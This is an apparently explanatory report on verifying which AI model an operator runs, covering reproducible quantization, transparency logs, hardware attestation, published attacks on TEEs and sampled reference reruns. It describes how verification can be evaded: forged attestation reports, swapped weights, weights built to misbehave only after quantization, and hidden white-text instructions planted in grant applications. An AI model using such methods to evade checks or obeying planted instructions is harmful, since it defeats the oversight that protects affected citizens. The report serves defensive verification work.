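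If the outputs aren't identical, a verifier has to decide whether the difference is harmless rounding or tampering. For one common 4-bit format, the honest rebuilds differed in 0.22% of the weights, usually by tiny amounts. Liu and Tsai simulated a quantizer who moves randomly chosen weights by one step each, and measured how many such changes a statistical test would miss. For this format, the smallest share of changed weights the test could detect was 0.02% if the verifier knew which two environments to compare, and about 0.2% if it had to allow for several. In a model the size of the ministry's, these shares would be 40 million and 400 million weights, though the percentages may not hold for a model so much larger.

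Even a lower threshold wouldn't make the test safe. In another experiment, Liu and Tsai changed only the weights that represent a single word, and kept every change below the test's threshold. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the test didn't detect the change. Liu and Tsai conclude that verifiers should require identical files, since that requirement exposes any change.

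Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight published files, two quantized versions of each of four models. The publisher had disclosed the original weights, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release, but these weren't enough to reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. After Liu and Tsai added the compiler setting and the precision at which the publisher had stored each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched exactly on the x86-64 machine and five on the Apple one. The calibration file contains statistics, computed by running the model on sample text, that the software uses to identify which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new version changed 141 of the model's 335 components.

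If the ministry quantizes its model, the manifest should include the hashes of the original weights and the calibration file, the precision of each part of the model, the software release, the compiler settings and the type of processor. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders repeat the work and publish signed reports of a match or mismatch in a transparency log, so that ordinary users don't have to repeat the work themselves.

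The experiments covered models of up to 14 billion weights and quantization on CPUs. Methods that quantize on GPUs may not be repeatable. And if someone prepares the original weights so that the model misbehaves only after quantization, repeating the quantization will reproduce the misbehaving model exactly.

### Models whose weights are secret

Independent rebuilding requires the weights, which a commercial developer won't give to strangers. A log can still record a closed model by holding a salted commitment to the manifest instead of the manifest itself. The auditor, who has seen the manifest and the salt, checks that they match the commitment and signs the log entry. Citizens then know that the logged version is the audited one without learning anything else about it. They can also see when the ministry switches versions.

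It is better to commit to each component separately, using a different salt for each. A court that wants to see the system prompt can then have the ministry open only that commitment, which keeps the weights secret.

The ministry could abuse this by logging ten commitments to ten different versions and, in a dispute, opening whichever one looks best. It therefore has to record in the log which commitment is in force and from what date, and verifiers should reject an entry whose period overlaps with another's.

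Meta's log already works partly this way. Outsiders can inspect its server programs, but the models and system prompts are private, according to PPC Land, so the log holds only their hashes. A researcher can see that Meta has changed a prompt but not whether the change was a spelling correction or a new political instruction. Governments that want to keep even the existence of a new version secret would need a sealed commitment that doesn't appear in a public log.

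### Someone has to read it

A transparency log doesn't stop anyone from deploying a bad version. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that a log can't guarantee that anybody inspected the software, though it does keep an operator from hiding a malicious build it has deployed. Witnesses don't guarantee inspection either, because they check only that the list is consistent and would sign a tree head that includes an unaudited manifest.

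On the web, a bank has reason to look for false certificates in its name, because it can have them revoked or press for the removal of the authority that issued them. Citizens who apply for benefits have no staff to check a log for them. The auditor could run a program that compares each new log entry with the list of versions it has examined and raises an alarm within minutes if there is no match. Somebody then has to act on the alarm, and a committee that can only write to the minister may wait a long time for a reply.

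Automatic refusal, as on Apple's phones, would be faster, but citizens reach the ministry through its own website, and the ministry can leave the check out of the site's code. An independent body, such as an ombudsman's office, could run a gateway that passes requests only to servers with logged and audited software. That would protect the citizens who write in, but the minister could still use a second model.

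## Making the hardware report which model was loaded

A verifier can learn from the log which versions the auditor approved, but not which version the ministry's machines have loaded. Having an inspector watch every start would be impractical, because machines restart often, sometimes at night. With remote attestation, the hardware instead signs a report of what was loaded. The report is only useful if the ministry's administrators can neither forge it nor tamper with the software afterwards, so the software has to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

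### How a TEE keeps the operator out

The administrator of an ordinary server can read and change anything in its memory. At the ministry, an administrator could load the audited model and then overwrite some of its weights. On current server processors, the usual protection against this is a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a real one with others. The program that manages them, the hypervisor, normally has full access to each one.

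Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how the chip maker AMD removes that access. A small secure processor on the same chip creates a separate encryption key for each confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor never gets the key, so it can read the machine's memory only in encrypted form. Encryption alone wouldn't stop it from restoring an old copy of a memory page, so the hardware also checks for pages that the hypervisor has replaced or moved.

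No chip can stop the ministry from switching the machine off. The design also assumes that whoever houses the machine won't physically attack the chip, which is a strong assumption when the operator is the adversary.

### One attestation from start to finish

For example, the ombudsman's gateway has to check a ministry server before forwarding a citizen's request. The gateway is the verifier, and the server has an AMD processor.

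When the server starts the confidential virtual machine, the secure processor hashes each page of memory that goes into it. Every step includes the result of the previous one:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

SHA-384 is in the same family as SHA-256 but produces a longer digest. The pages contain the firmware, the Linux kernel, a small set of start-up files, and the kernel command line, which is a line of text with the kernel's settings. The final digest, called the measurement, changes if the ministry changes one byte or loads the same pages in a different order.

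The gateway now sends the server a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The software inside the virtual machine has already created a pair of keys for encrypted connections. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and asks the secure processor for a report that includes the hash in a 64-byte field for such data.

The secure processor adds the measurement, the firmware versions and the machine's security settings to the report, which is about 1 KB long, and signs it. It derives the signing key from the firmware versions and from secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacturing, so each chip has its own key, and the key changes when the firmware does.

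The gateway has to make sure that this key belongs to a real AMD chip. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the chip's key. The gateway downloads the certificates, compares the root with a copy it already holds, checks each signature, and confirms that AMD hasn't revoked the chip's certificate.

The report is now known to be genuine, but it could still describe the wrong software. So the gateway looks up the measurement in the transparency log, checks the security settings and firmware versions, and recomputes the hash of the nonce and the public key. If everything matches, it encrypts the citizen's request with that public key. The private key exists only inside the attested machine, so if the ministry diverted the request to another server, that server couldn't read it.

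If the gateway skipped one of these checks, the attestation would still appear to succeed, but the ministry could exploit the omission:

| Skipped check | What the ministry could do |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Present an old report, such as one from a machine whose private key has since leaked |
| Signature | Write the report itself and insert whatever measurement the log requires |
| Stored copy of AMD's root | Supply a fake root and a chain of fake certificates |
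| Revocation | Use a chip whose key AMD no longer trusts |
| Measurement | Run any software it likes in a genuine TEE |
| Debug setting | Use the debugging functions to get into the isolated machine |
| Firmware version | Run old firmware with a known flaw |
| Public key | Forward a genuine report from an audited server and answer from a different one |

By the time the gateway detects a wrong measurement, the altered software is already running. AMD offers an optional way to prevent this, in which the auditor signs the expected measurement in advance and the secure processor blocks the start if the actual measurement differs. The ministry could leave out the signed value, but the report would then lack the hash of the auditor's key, and the gateway could reject the server for that reason. The gateway would also need to store only the auditor's key, not the measurement of every approved version.

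Intel's equivalent, TDX, differs mainly in what signs the report. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the hardware first produces an unsigned report for the virtual machine. A small isolated program on the same computer, the quoting enclave, then confirms that the report comes from that computer and signs it with a key that Intel vouches for. TDX also splits the measurement across five registers. One covers the initial virtual machine, and the others cover the firmware, the kernel, the operating system and the workload, so a verifier that finds a mismatch can see which stage changed.

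### A separate report from the GPU

GPUs do most of the model's arithmetic, and they have to produce their own report. NVIDIA has published few details of how this works on its H100, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it, partly by intercepting the traffic between the GPU and its software.

NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each GPU. The GPU derives an attestation key from this key and measurements of its firmware, and signs its reports with the attestation key. A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA's root. Some of these certificates come from the driver, the software that controls the GPU. Someone could have tampered with the driver, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. The verifier also supplies a nonce, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, and the GPU includes it in the report.

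The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct hashes for those versions, and compares each hash in the report with the corresponding one on the list.

NVIDIA compiles those lists, and it has never seen the ministry's model. A successful check shows that the GPU is genuine and has the right firmware, but a genuine GPU will run any model the processor sends it. Intel (2026) therefore says that a GPU is not a complete TEE on its own and recommends attesting both chips together. The processor's report identifies the software that controls the GPU, and the GPU's report shows that this software isn't sending weights and citizens' letters to an unprotected device. The two chips also set up shared keys and encrypt the data passing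 between them, because the operator can tap the connection.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the ministry's weights alone would fill five. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time because their server didn't yet support isolation across several GPUs. Such isolation is now supported. Intel's attestation service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the links between GPUs are encrypted too.

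### The weights load after the measurement

So far, neither report covers the weights. AMD's measurement is final once the virtual machine starts, and the inference software reads the weights from disk only after that. Asad and colleagues say that the hardware doesn't measure files from disks or any code the machine downloads later. The ministry could run exactly the software in the log with different weights on the disk and still pass every check in the table.

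One solution would be to include the weights in the start-up image, so that the hardware hashes them with everything else. Tinfoil, the hosting company that published a tool for packaging models, decided against this. Most of the image is the same for every model, so the company wanted to keep one image and attach different models to it.

Another solution is to have the machine record what it opens. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes a part of Linux that hashes files as programs access them and adds each hash to a list. It also feeds each hash into a protected register:

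new value = hash(old value, new entry)

The verifier recomputes the register's value from the list, compares it with the attested value, and looks in the list for the hash of the audited weights. Nobody can set the register directly, so an administrator can't remove an entry from the list without causing a mismatch. The check exposes a substitution only after the wrong weights have loaded.

Tinfoil's system, Modelwrap, stops the wrong weights from loading. The company's packaging tool produces a root hash, which is a fingerprint of the weights, and the company puts it in the kernel command line. The hardware measures the command line, so the measurement includes the fingerprint before any weights are read. Linux protects the disk with dm-verity, a part of the kernel that uses Merkle trees. When the inference software reads a block from the disk, dm-verity checks the block against the root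 hash. If it doesn't match, the software gets an error instead of the data.

Suppose the ministry wants to load a version that will sort citizens by their political views. It has three obvious ways to try:

- It can replace the weights on the disk, but the first altered block will cause a read error.
- It can also replace the root hash in the command line. The weights will then load, but the measurement will change, and the gateway won't find it in the log.
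- It can replace the kernel with one that skips the check, which changes the measurement as well.

Modelwrap checks every read because the ministry controls the disk. If the software verified the weights once and read them again later, the hypervisor could supply the audited file for the check and a different one for the second read.

All the performance figures come from Tinfoil. Packaging its 554 GB model takes about 13 minutes and happens only once, and the hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks, so a three-minute load would take nearly five and a half minutes. That delay is trivial for a service that restarts its machines once a week. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity does no further checks and the model runs at full speed.

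Once the weights are loaded, their integrity depends on the TEE's isolation and on the attested software. If that software accepts an adapter over the network, the ministry can alter the model's behavior without changing the disk or the measurement. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the software doesn't allow this. The system prompt also needs protection. It can be stored on the checked disk or in the measured settings, but if the ministry's website adds it to each request instead, neither report will cover it.

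Modelwrap also works with secret weights. Citizens could see from an unchanged root hash that the ministry was still using the same model, even if they couldn't inspect the model itself. Tinfoil adds that the owner of a private model can encrypt the disk and give the key only to an attested machine. If the developer delivered its model to the ministry this way, the ministry's staff would never have a readable copy to run elsewhere.

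### Who examines the evidence

Few users could carry out all these checks themselves. *RFC 9334*, from the internet's main standards body, the IETF, describes two ways to delegate them to a verifier. In the background-check model, the user passes the machine's evidence to a verifier of their choice. In the passport model, the machine first gets a verifier's approval and then shows it to users.

The AI company Cohere uses both in Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs its models for customers inside TEEs. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the customer installs a program called a proxy, which sends no data until the attestation succeeds. What the proxy does depends on the server's processor:

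| | AMD server | Intel server (passport) |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the processor's evidence | The customer's proxy | Intel Trust Authority, an online service |
| Who examines the GPU's evidence | NVIDIA's online service | NVIDIA's online service |
| What the proxy receives | The evidence itself | A signed token |
| How the proxy knows it is recent | It sent the nonce | The token expires after a few minutes |

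The AMD arrangement suits a suspicious customer better because the proxy runs on the customer's own machine and the only outside examiner is NVIDIA. With the Intel arrangement, the customer must trust that Intel's service examined the evidence correctly. A customer who uses an Intel server already depends on Intel's chips, but the service adds employees and computers that could fail or be corrupted. Intel offers proof that the service ran unmodified software inside TEEs. Those TEEs also rely on Intel's chips, so the proof helps against a dishonest employee but not against a flaw in the chips.

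Tokens are much easier to use, because the customer only has to check a signature, an expiry date and a few values. But if NVIDIA's online service is unavailable, Intel issues no token for a machine with a GPU, and the ministry's citizens would have to wait. Intel's service can instead check the GPU's evidence with a local verifier, though that verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

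Cohere's customers can also click a green shield in an app to see a vault's attestation results. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns them not to rely on it, because nothing ties the display to the connection that carries their data. A badge on the ministry's website saying "audited model" would have the same problem, because the ministry could show it to everyone whichever model was answering their questions.

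In both arrangements, the evidence has to match a policy, a list of expected measurements that Cohere publishes. Cohere wrote the software that the policy approves, so a match alone would show only that Cohere was running what it said it was running. Cohere says the software is open source and reproducible, and it records its policy releases in the public log Rekor. A customer can rebuild the software and compare the measurements. But Cohere's list of what the evidence covers includes the firmware, kernel, inference software and container policy (the rules about which programs may run), and not the model's weights. A customer who wants to know which model is running should ask whether the evidence also covers the weights.

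Customers can't rebuild software whose source is secret, so they can't learn what the software does from a matching hash. For this case, Imamura proposes two public programs that run in TEEs. One compiles the secret source code and signs a statement that links the hash of the source to the measurement of the compiled program. The other tests the same source and links its hash to the test results. A verifier who sees that measurement in an attestation can trace it back to the tests without seeing the source code.

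Imamura built a small prototype of the testing program, which ran a security scanner on Python code inside an Intel TEE. He writes that the design could also handle a model's weights, but he didn't try this with the prototype. He also warns that a developer could run many tests and publish only the favourable results. The verifier should therefore decide in advance which tests it requires.

### A design for grant applications

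In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) applies attestation to a public agency that resembles the ministry. The agency uses an AI model to help score grant applications, and a human panel makes the final decisions. It wants to keep the model and the scoring rules secret, because applicants who knew them could tailor their applications to the model instead of focusing on the science. A rejected applicant wants to know that the agency used the model and rules it had declared, and that the model received the application as submitted.

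In Bicakci's design, the agency signs a manifest with the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and inference software. It publishes the manifest in a transparency log when it adopts the policy, so it can't change the rules retroactively. The TEE's measurement has to match the manifest. For each application, the TEE signs a bundle that contains:

- the hash of the file that the applicant submitted
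- the hash of the cleaned text
- the hash of everything the model received, including the scoring rules
- the model's output and its hash
- the measurement and the attestation report
- a timestamp from an independent service

An appeals board could use the bundle to check which model and rules produced a score, and whether anyone had altered the score afterwards. This would benefit the applicant, because an ordinary attestation only shows what a machine loaded.

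Applicants might hide instructions to the model in their files, for example in white text on a white page, so the cleaning software removes hidden text and records anything suspicious. But this software runs outside the TEE, where the agency could also delete a paragraph that helps the applicant. To detect that, the board would have to repeat the cleaning on the original file and compare the hashes.

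This is a proposal, and Bicakci reports no prototype or measurements of speed or cost. He writes that an agency should measure these in its own system. He also leaves open whether the hardware would measure the weights directly or measure "a verifiable pointer to sealed weights". The pointer would need something like Modelwrap to enforce it. He recognises that an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains the manifest that others use to judge it, and would prefer an independent body to maintain it.

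The design also doesn't stop the agency from choosing among several scores for the same application. A model that picks its words at random can give a different score each time, so the agency could run an application ten times, keep the bundle with the score it wanted, and delete the other nine. The remaining bundle would pass every check. To prevent this, the software in the TEE could withhold each score until the log confirmed that it had recorded the run, so that the appeals board would find all ten.

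## How far hardware reports can be trusted, and for how large a model

When the ombudsman's gateway accepts an attestation report from a ministry server, it relies on the chip maker, which maintains the keys, the chip's firmware and the list of revoked devices, and on the ministry, which has physical custody of the server.

### What a valid report depends on

AMD keeps its root key in protected hardware and uses it only to sign an intermediate key for each processor family. Anyone who obtained an intermediate key could issue certificates for chips that don't exist. Asad and colleagues add that the verifier has to trust that AMD didn't build a back door into the chip. A verifier in another country might also ask whether the chip maker's government could order it to misuse the keys.

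The firmware produces the report, so a flaw in the firmware can make the report worthless. A verifier can require a minimum firmware version. AMD's newest report format also lists which security fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now. Outsiders have a harder time looking for flaws in NVIDIA's GPUs. Gu and colleagues conclude that the GPUs' protection secures the bulk of the data but not always the information around it, and that the closed components still hinder security analysis.

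A chip maker can revoke a chip only if it knows the chip has been compromised. If the ministry extracted a signing key from one of its own servers, it would have no reason to tell AMD. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that even an honest owner has to report the problem and may then wait some time for the chip maker to act.

AMD's design relies on the company that houses a server not to physically attack the chip, even though it treats that company's administrators as hostile. This makes some sense for a large cloud provider, which would lose customers if it were caught tampering with their machines. But the ministry owns the building, employs the technicians and is itself the suspect. It can take a server into a back room for a month without anyone outside knowing.

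### Attacks on current hardware

In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks that require physical access to the machine. TEE.fail defeats the current protections of Intel and AMD server processors. Battering RAM lets an attacker read and change memory protected by SGX, an older Intel technology for isolating programs.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at under $1,000, which won't deter a ministry. Sakurai explains that on Intel machines, an attacker can then forge attestation reports. The gateway would receive a flawless report naming the audited model from a machine running something else. A separate GPU report wouldn't solve this. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that their attack also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's isolation.

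In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), Shen and Qin reported that they had extracted a root secret from AMD's Milan generation of server processors using only software. Anyone who has this secret can forge reports for any firmware version. Because the attack needs no physical access, a dishonest administrator could carry it out even if the server room is guarded.

### How the chip makers responded

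Intel said that physical attacks such as Battering RAM were beyond what its memory encryption was designed to withstand, and that it didn't plan to list them in the public register of vulnerabilities. It kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also announced no fixes, for the same reason, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), though neither company disputes that the attacks work.

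In practice they have done somewhat more than this suggests. Intel recommends a stricter memory mode on its newer Xeon processors, which gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, although these processors are still vulnerable to TEE.fail. AMD's firmware now checks the memory for one kind of tampering at startup and includes the result in the attestation report. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also lists fixes, released in December 2025, for another attack that requires physical access and that AMD considered out of scope.

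AMD's response on Milan is harder to accept. AMD's bulletin *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step of Shen and Qin's work a "legacy attack" and says AMD mitigated it in 2021. The bulletin doesn't mention the extraction of the root secret. Shen and Qin print a reply from AMD, dated April 29, 2026, in which an internal expert saw no need to act on the extraction because it depends on the earlier flaw.

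The main problem for a verifier is that an attacker with the root secret can forge a report that lists the newest firmware, which will pass the gateway's minimum-version check. The cautious policy is to refuse Milan processors altogether. Each processor family has its own intermediate key, so the gateway can do this by no longer accepting Milan's.

### Accepting only machines in known places

A report forged with a stolen key still identifies the chip the key came from, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to an ID number unique to that chip. The gateway can therefore keep a list of chips in well-guarded places and refuse reports from all others, including those in any server that the ministry has secretly taken apart.

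Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call this kind of evidence "proof of cloud". They argue that attestation already assumes a trustworthy data center and that this assumption should be explicit and verifiable. The schemes differ mainly in who keeps the list.

Google keeps a public registry of the machines in its own cloud. According to Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research organisation, anyone can look up the ID from an Intel attestation there to see whether the machine is Google's. The verifier has to trust Google to keep the registry accurate and its buildings secure. Microsoft's cloud gives customers less to check. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Microsoft's attestation service as a proprietary black box whose signature customers have to take on trust.

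Rezabek and colleagues, several of whom work at Flashbots, use a second piece of hardware instead of a list. Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that keeps its own record of the software the server started with. Cloud providers also give virtual machines a software version of it. In the proposed design, the provider certifies the TPM, and the verifier requests a report from both the processor and the TPM. A cryptographic link between the reports shows that they come from the same machine. Without the link, the operator could combine a valid processor report from a server on its own premises with a valid TPM report from the provider's data center.

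This design was built for Intel machines in Google's cloud. It could work on AMD processors only if they recorded later stages of the start-up. If someone broke the link to the TPM, the verifier would still have ordinary attestation. Sakurai objects that a TPM has weaknesses of its own, and that getting a report from it takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance spreads trust among several organisations, which jointly maintain a signed registry that matches chip IDs with physical locations. Registering a machine can involve members visiting it in person and attaching tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority has to approve each addition, as Sakurai describes. A verifier has to trust that most members are honest, which is easier than trusting one company, but each registration takes a lot of work.

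All of this helps if the ministry rents its servers. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a disinterested third party because the provider would lose more in reputation from an attack than it could gain. That is plausible when the customer is a bank, but a government can offer its largest domestic provider a contract or give it a secret order, and the provider may then no longer be disinterested. If the ministry runs the model on its own premises, no cloud company can vouch for the machines.

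### A second organisation's endorsement

Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, lets any organisation vouch for machines. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD can supply cloud providers with signing keys that identify the provider. TEE Anchor works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Suppose the ombudsman's office uses it for the ministry's servers:

1. An inspector from the office attends the installation of each server and obtains an attestation report from it.
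2. The inspector checks the report against the chip maker's certificates, copies the chip ID into a new certificate and signs it with the office's key.
3. When the server later sends a report to the gateway, the gateway carries out the usual checks and then compares the chip ID in the report with the one in the office's certificate.
4. If the ministry sells or moves the server, the office revokes its certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

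The gateway's check now depends on trusting the chip maker and the ombudsman's office. It matters a great deal that the office signs the certificates. The design would run just as well if the ministry signed them, but the ministry is the party under suspicion and would be vouching for itself.

The certificate also doesn't protect the servers from physical tampering. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't get at the endorsed machines and leaves their physical security to the organisation that endorses them. The ombudsman's office would therefore have to control access to the server room, which is a much bigger job than signing certificates. It would also have to guard against earlier tampering. If the ministry extracted a key from a server before inviting the inspector, the stolen key would carry an endorsed chip ID. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset the relevant secrets when they install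 a machine, where the hardware allows it. The office could also buy the servers itself and have them delivered to its own staff.

Sakurai, who works for the Japanese company Acompany, tested a prototype of the software for speed and compatibility. The Arm version ran on an emulator because there was no production hardware for it yet. Tests of a prototype can't establish whether an ombudsman's office can keep a determined ministry out of its own basement, since that depends on guards and budgets.

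### Sealing or replacing the machine

If the ministry has to keep the servers, the ombudsman's office could put them in a sealed enclosure that prevents physical attacks or at least detects and records them. *AViD Workshop 2026* recommends using such enclosures alongside confidential computing (running software in TEEs). One speaker, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, presented ways to detect tampering from the hardware's physical properties.

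To get at a server inside a sealed enclosure, the ministry has to break the seal unnoticed or explain why it is broken. That should discourage a minister who wants secrecy, but not one who no longer cares about getting caught. The verifier has to trust the people who designed and installed the enclosure, and the inspectors who read its records. If the inspectors visit once a year, the ministry may have eleven months to use whatever it took.

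According to the workshop summary, reports generated by a data center's hardware are probably insufficient on their own against the strongest adversaries, such as a state that controls the data center. The summary suggests adding outside measurements, such as the power the machines draw. These are coarser than attestation but don't depend on keys stored in a machine the adversary controls.

Replacing the hardware would be the most direct remedy. Sakurai writes that fixing TEE.fail and Battering RAM requires changes to the memory encryption built into the processor, so a software update won't be enough. Intel once sold a version of SGX for personal computers that resisted attacks of this class, but discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust replacement. The ministry could at least replace its Milan servers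 with a later AMD generation, which would remove the one weakness on this list that an administrator can exploit without physical access to the server.

The verifier would still have to trust the maker of a new chip. Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots, another speaker at the workshop, outlined ways to develop open-source hardware that outsiders could inspect for flaws. Publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it, so someone would also have to examine finished chips.

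### Fitting the model into protected memory

The ministry's model is fairly small, and many commercial models are larger. The memory that a model's weights take up, in bytes, is

number of weights × bits per weight / 8.

A common type of AI server has eight GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total:

| Model | Memory for the weights | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's, 200 billion weights at 16 bits | 400 GB | 1 |
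| 1 trillion weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 1 |
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2 |
| 1 trillion weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 4 |

The GPUs also need memory for the text of every request they are working on. With a trillion weights at 4 bits, a server has 140 GB left for this, which limits how many citizens it can answer at once. Quantization can keep a large model on a single server, but the auditor must have examined the 4-bit version.

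The confidential virtual machine also needs access to all eight GPUs. One mode described in NVIDIA's release notes gives each virtual machine a single GPU, which couldn't hold even a 4-bit copy of the ministry's model.

### Attesting several linked servers

When a model needs two servers, each holds part of the weights, and they exchange intermediate results for every word of the answer. The gateway connects to only one of them. If it checks only that one, the ministry could attach a second server with altered weights and change the answers without affecting the first server's report.

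So the gateway needs a report from each virtual machine and each GPU, or 2 + 16 = 18 reports for two servers and 4 + 32 = 36 for four. It must also check that the servers are connected only to each other. One way is to have each server list its partners' public keys and put the hash of that list in the 64-byte field of its report. Asad and colleagues describe using the field this way for any document that a report should cover. The servers then encrypt their traffic with those keys and refuse connections from any machine that isn't on the list.

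The manifest has to specify which part of the weights belongs on each server, because two correct files in the wrong places make a different model. If a server fails and a spare replaces it, the list of keys changes and the gateway has to check the group again.

More hardware also means more false alarms. NVIDIA warns that some H100-generation GPUs permanently switch off faulty memory channels, and that older drivers then report a mismatch even without tampering. If one GPU in a hundred had this problem, a group of 16 would fail about 15% of the time. A newer driver recognises this repair. The gateway should require that driver; otherwise the ministry could blame every failed check on a repair.

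### What the protection costs

Checking a report takes little time. In Sakurai's tests, TEE Anchor added about 5.2 milliseconds (36%) to the ordinary check of an Intel report, for a total of about 20 milliseconds. The tests left out producing the report and sending it over a network. If the gateway checked a report for each of the ministry's eleven to twelve requests a second, it would be busy less than a quarter of the time. A TPM that needs 550 milliseconds per report produces fewer than two a second, so with the TPM design the gateway would have to check each server at intervals and reuse the result for the requests in between.

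Isolation can also slow the model. The slowdown in the Attestable Audits prototype, which ran its model on an ordinary processor, doesn't apply to isolated GPUs, which do arithmetic at their normal speed and lose time mostly in moving data. In NVIDIA's single-GPU mode, for example, encrypted data passes through a staging area on its way between the processor and the GPU. A model that stays in GPU memory makes few large transfers after loading, but one that keeps moving data back and forth is delayed by this extra step every time. The ministry would have to time its own model with the protection on and off, preferably at its busiest hour.

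### The very largest models

In May, *AViD Workshop 2026* described current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because their weights take up several terabytes. The summary gives no measurements, but the claim is consistent with the arithmetic, since a 3 TB model would need five servers of the kind in the table and 45 reports.

NVIDIA's answer is to make the protected unit larger. It says that confidential computing on its Vera Rubin NVL72 covers the whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that the rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection between these chips and is the first to do so at this scale. Even if each GPU had only the 80 GB of memory of an H100, the rack would hold 5.76 TB, so a model of several terabytes would fit without any connection leaving the rack.

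NVIDIA now says the rack is in full production, so the workshop's judgement may soon be out of date for anyone who can buy one. The security claims still come from NVIDIA itself, and the closed components that hampered Gu and colleagues on a single H100 would be a bigger obstacle on a rack of 72 GPUs. For models with trillions of weights, NVIDIA promotes the rack together with separate racks of another chip, the Groq 3 LPX. If part of the model runs on those, the verifier also needs attestation from them and from the connection between the racks.

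## Rerunning a sample of answers on a trusted machine

In a reference run, the verifier repeats an inference on a machine it trusts, using the audited weights, and compares the result with the answer the citizen received. If the ministry used other weights or another system prompt, the comparison should show it. Unlike an attestation report, which comes from a server in the ministry's own building, a reference run does not depend on chips that the ministry could tamper with.

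### From the log to the comparison

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a system of this kind for AI companies that worry about theft of their weights. One server logs every request and answer, and an isolated server reruns a random selection. In the ministry's case, the ombudsman's gateway can keep the log:

1. For each request, the gateway draws a random seed and sends it to the ministry's server with the citizen's letter.
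2. When the answer comes back, the gateway logs the letter, the seed and the answer.
3. At the end of the day, the gateway publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the log, so that nobody can change an entry unnoticed.
4. The verifier draws a random sample of the entries.
5. The verifier adds the system prompt and chat template from the manifest to each sampled letter, runs the audited weights on the result, and compares the outcome with the logged answer.

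The verifier has to draw the sample after the model has answered. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the adversary cannot predict which messages the verifier will pick or change the odds of a message being picked. If the ministry knew the sample in advance, it could use the audited model for those letters and another model for the rest. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes a different check, but for the same reason it has the provider commit to its records before the verifier asks anything.

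The gateway should also choose the seed. Otherwise the ministry could try a hundred seeds and report the one whose answer it liked best, and the reference run would match. An altered system prompt would also pass if the verifier took the prompt from the ministry instead of the manifest. Only the ministry can supply the records that the model looks up in the benefits register, so the verifier has to check those against the register separately.

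If officials use a model without going through the gateway, their requests never enter the log and no reference run can examine them.

### Why the same input can give different answers

Even an honest server may not reproduce its own answer, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

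A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and how it groups them depends on the type of GPU, the software version and the batch, which is the set of requests the server processes together. A citizen's letter may share a batch with thirty others at noon and none at midnight. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Each expert can take only a limited number of tokens from a batch, so the experts that handle one citizen's letter can depend on which other letters are in the batch.

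The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can determine which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which sent one input to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different outputs. A verifier therefore can't treat every mismatch as fraud, and a dishonest operator can blame a real substitution on rounding.

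### How a shared seed narrows the choice

Karvonen and colleagues use the seed to separate the two cases. A model gives every possible next token a score. Much of today's inference software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines these random numbers, so a verifier who knows the seed can recompute them. For example:

| Next token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
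|---|---|---|---|
| "refused" | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| "approved" | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| "deferred" | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

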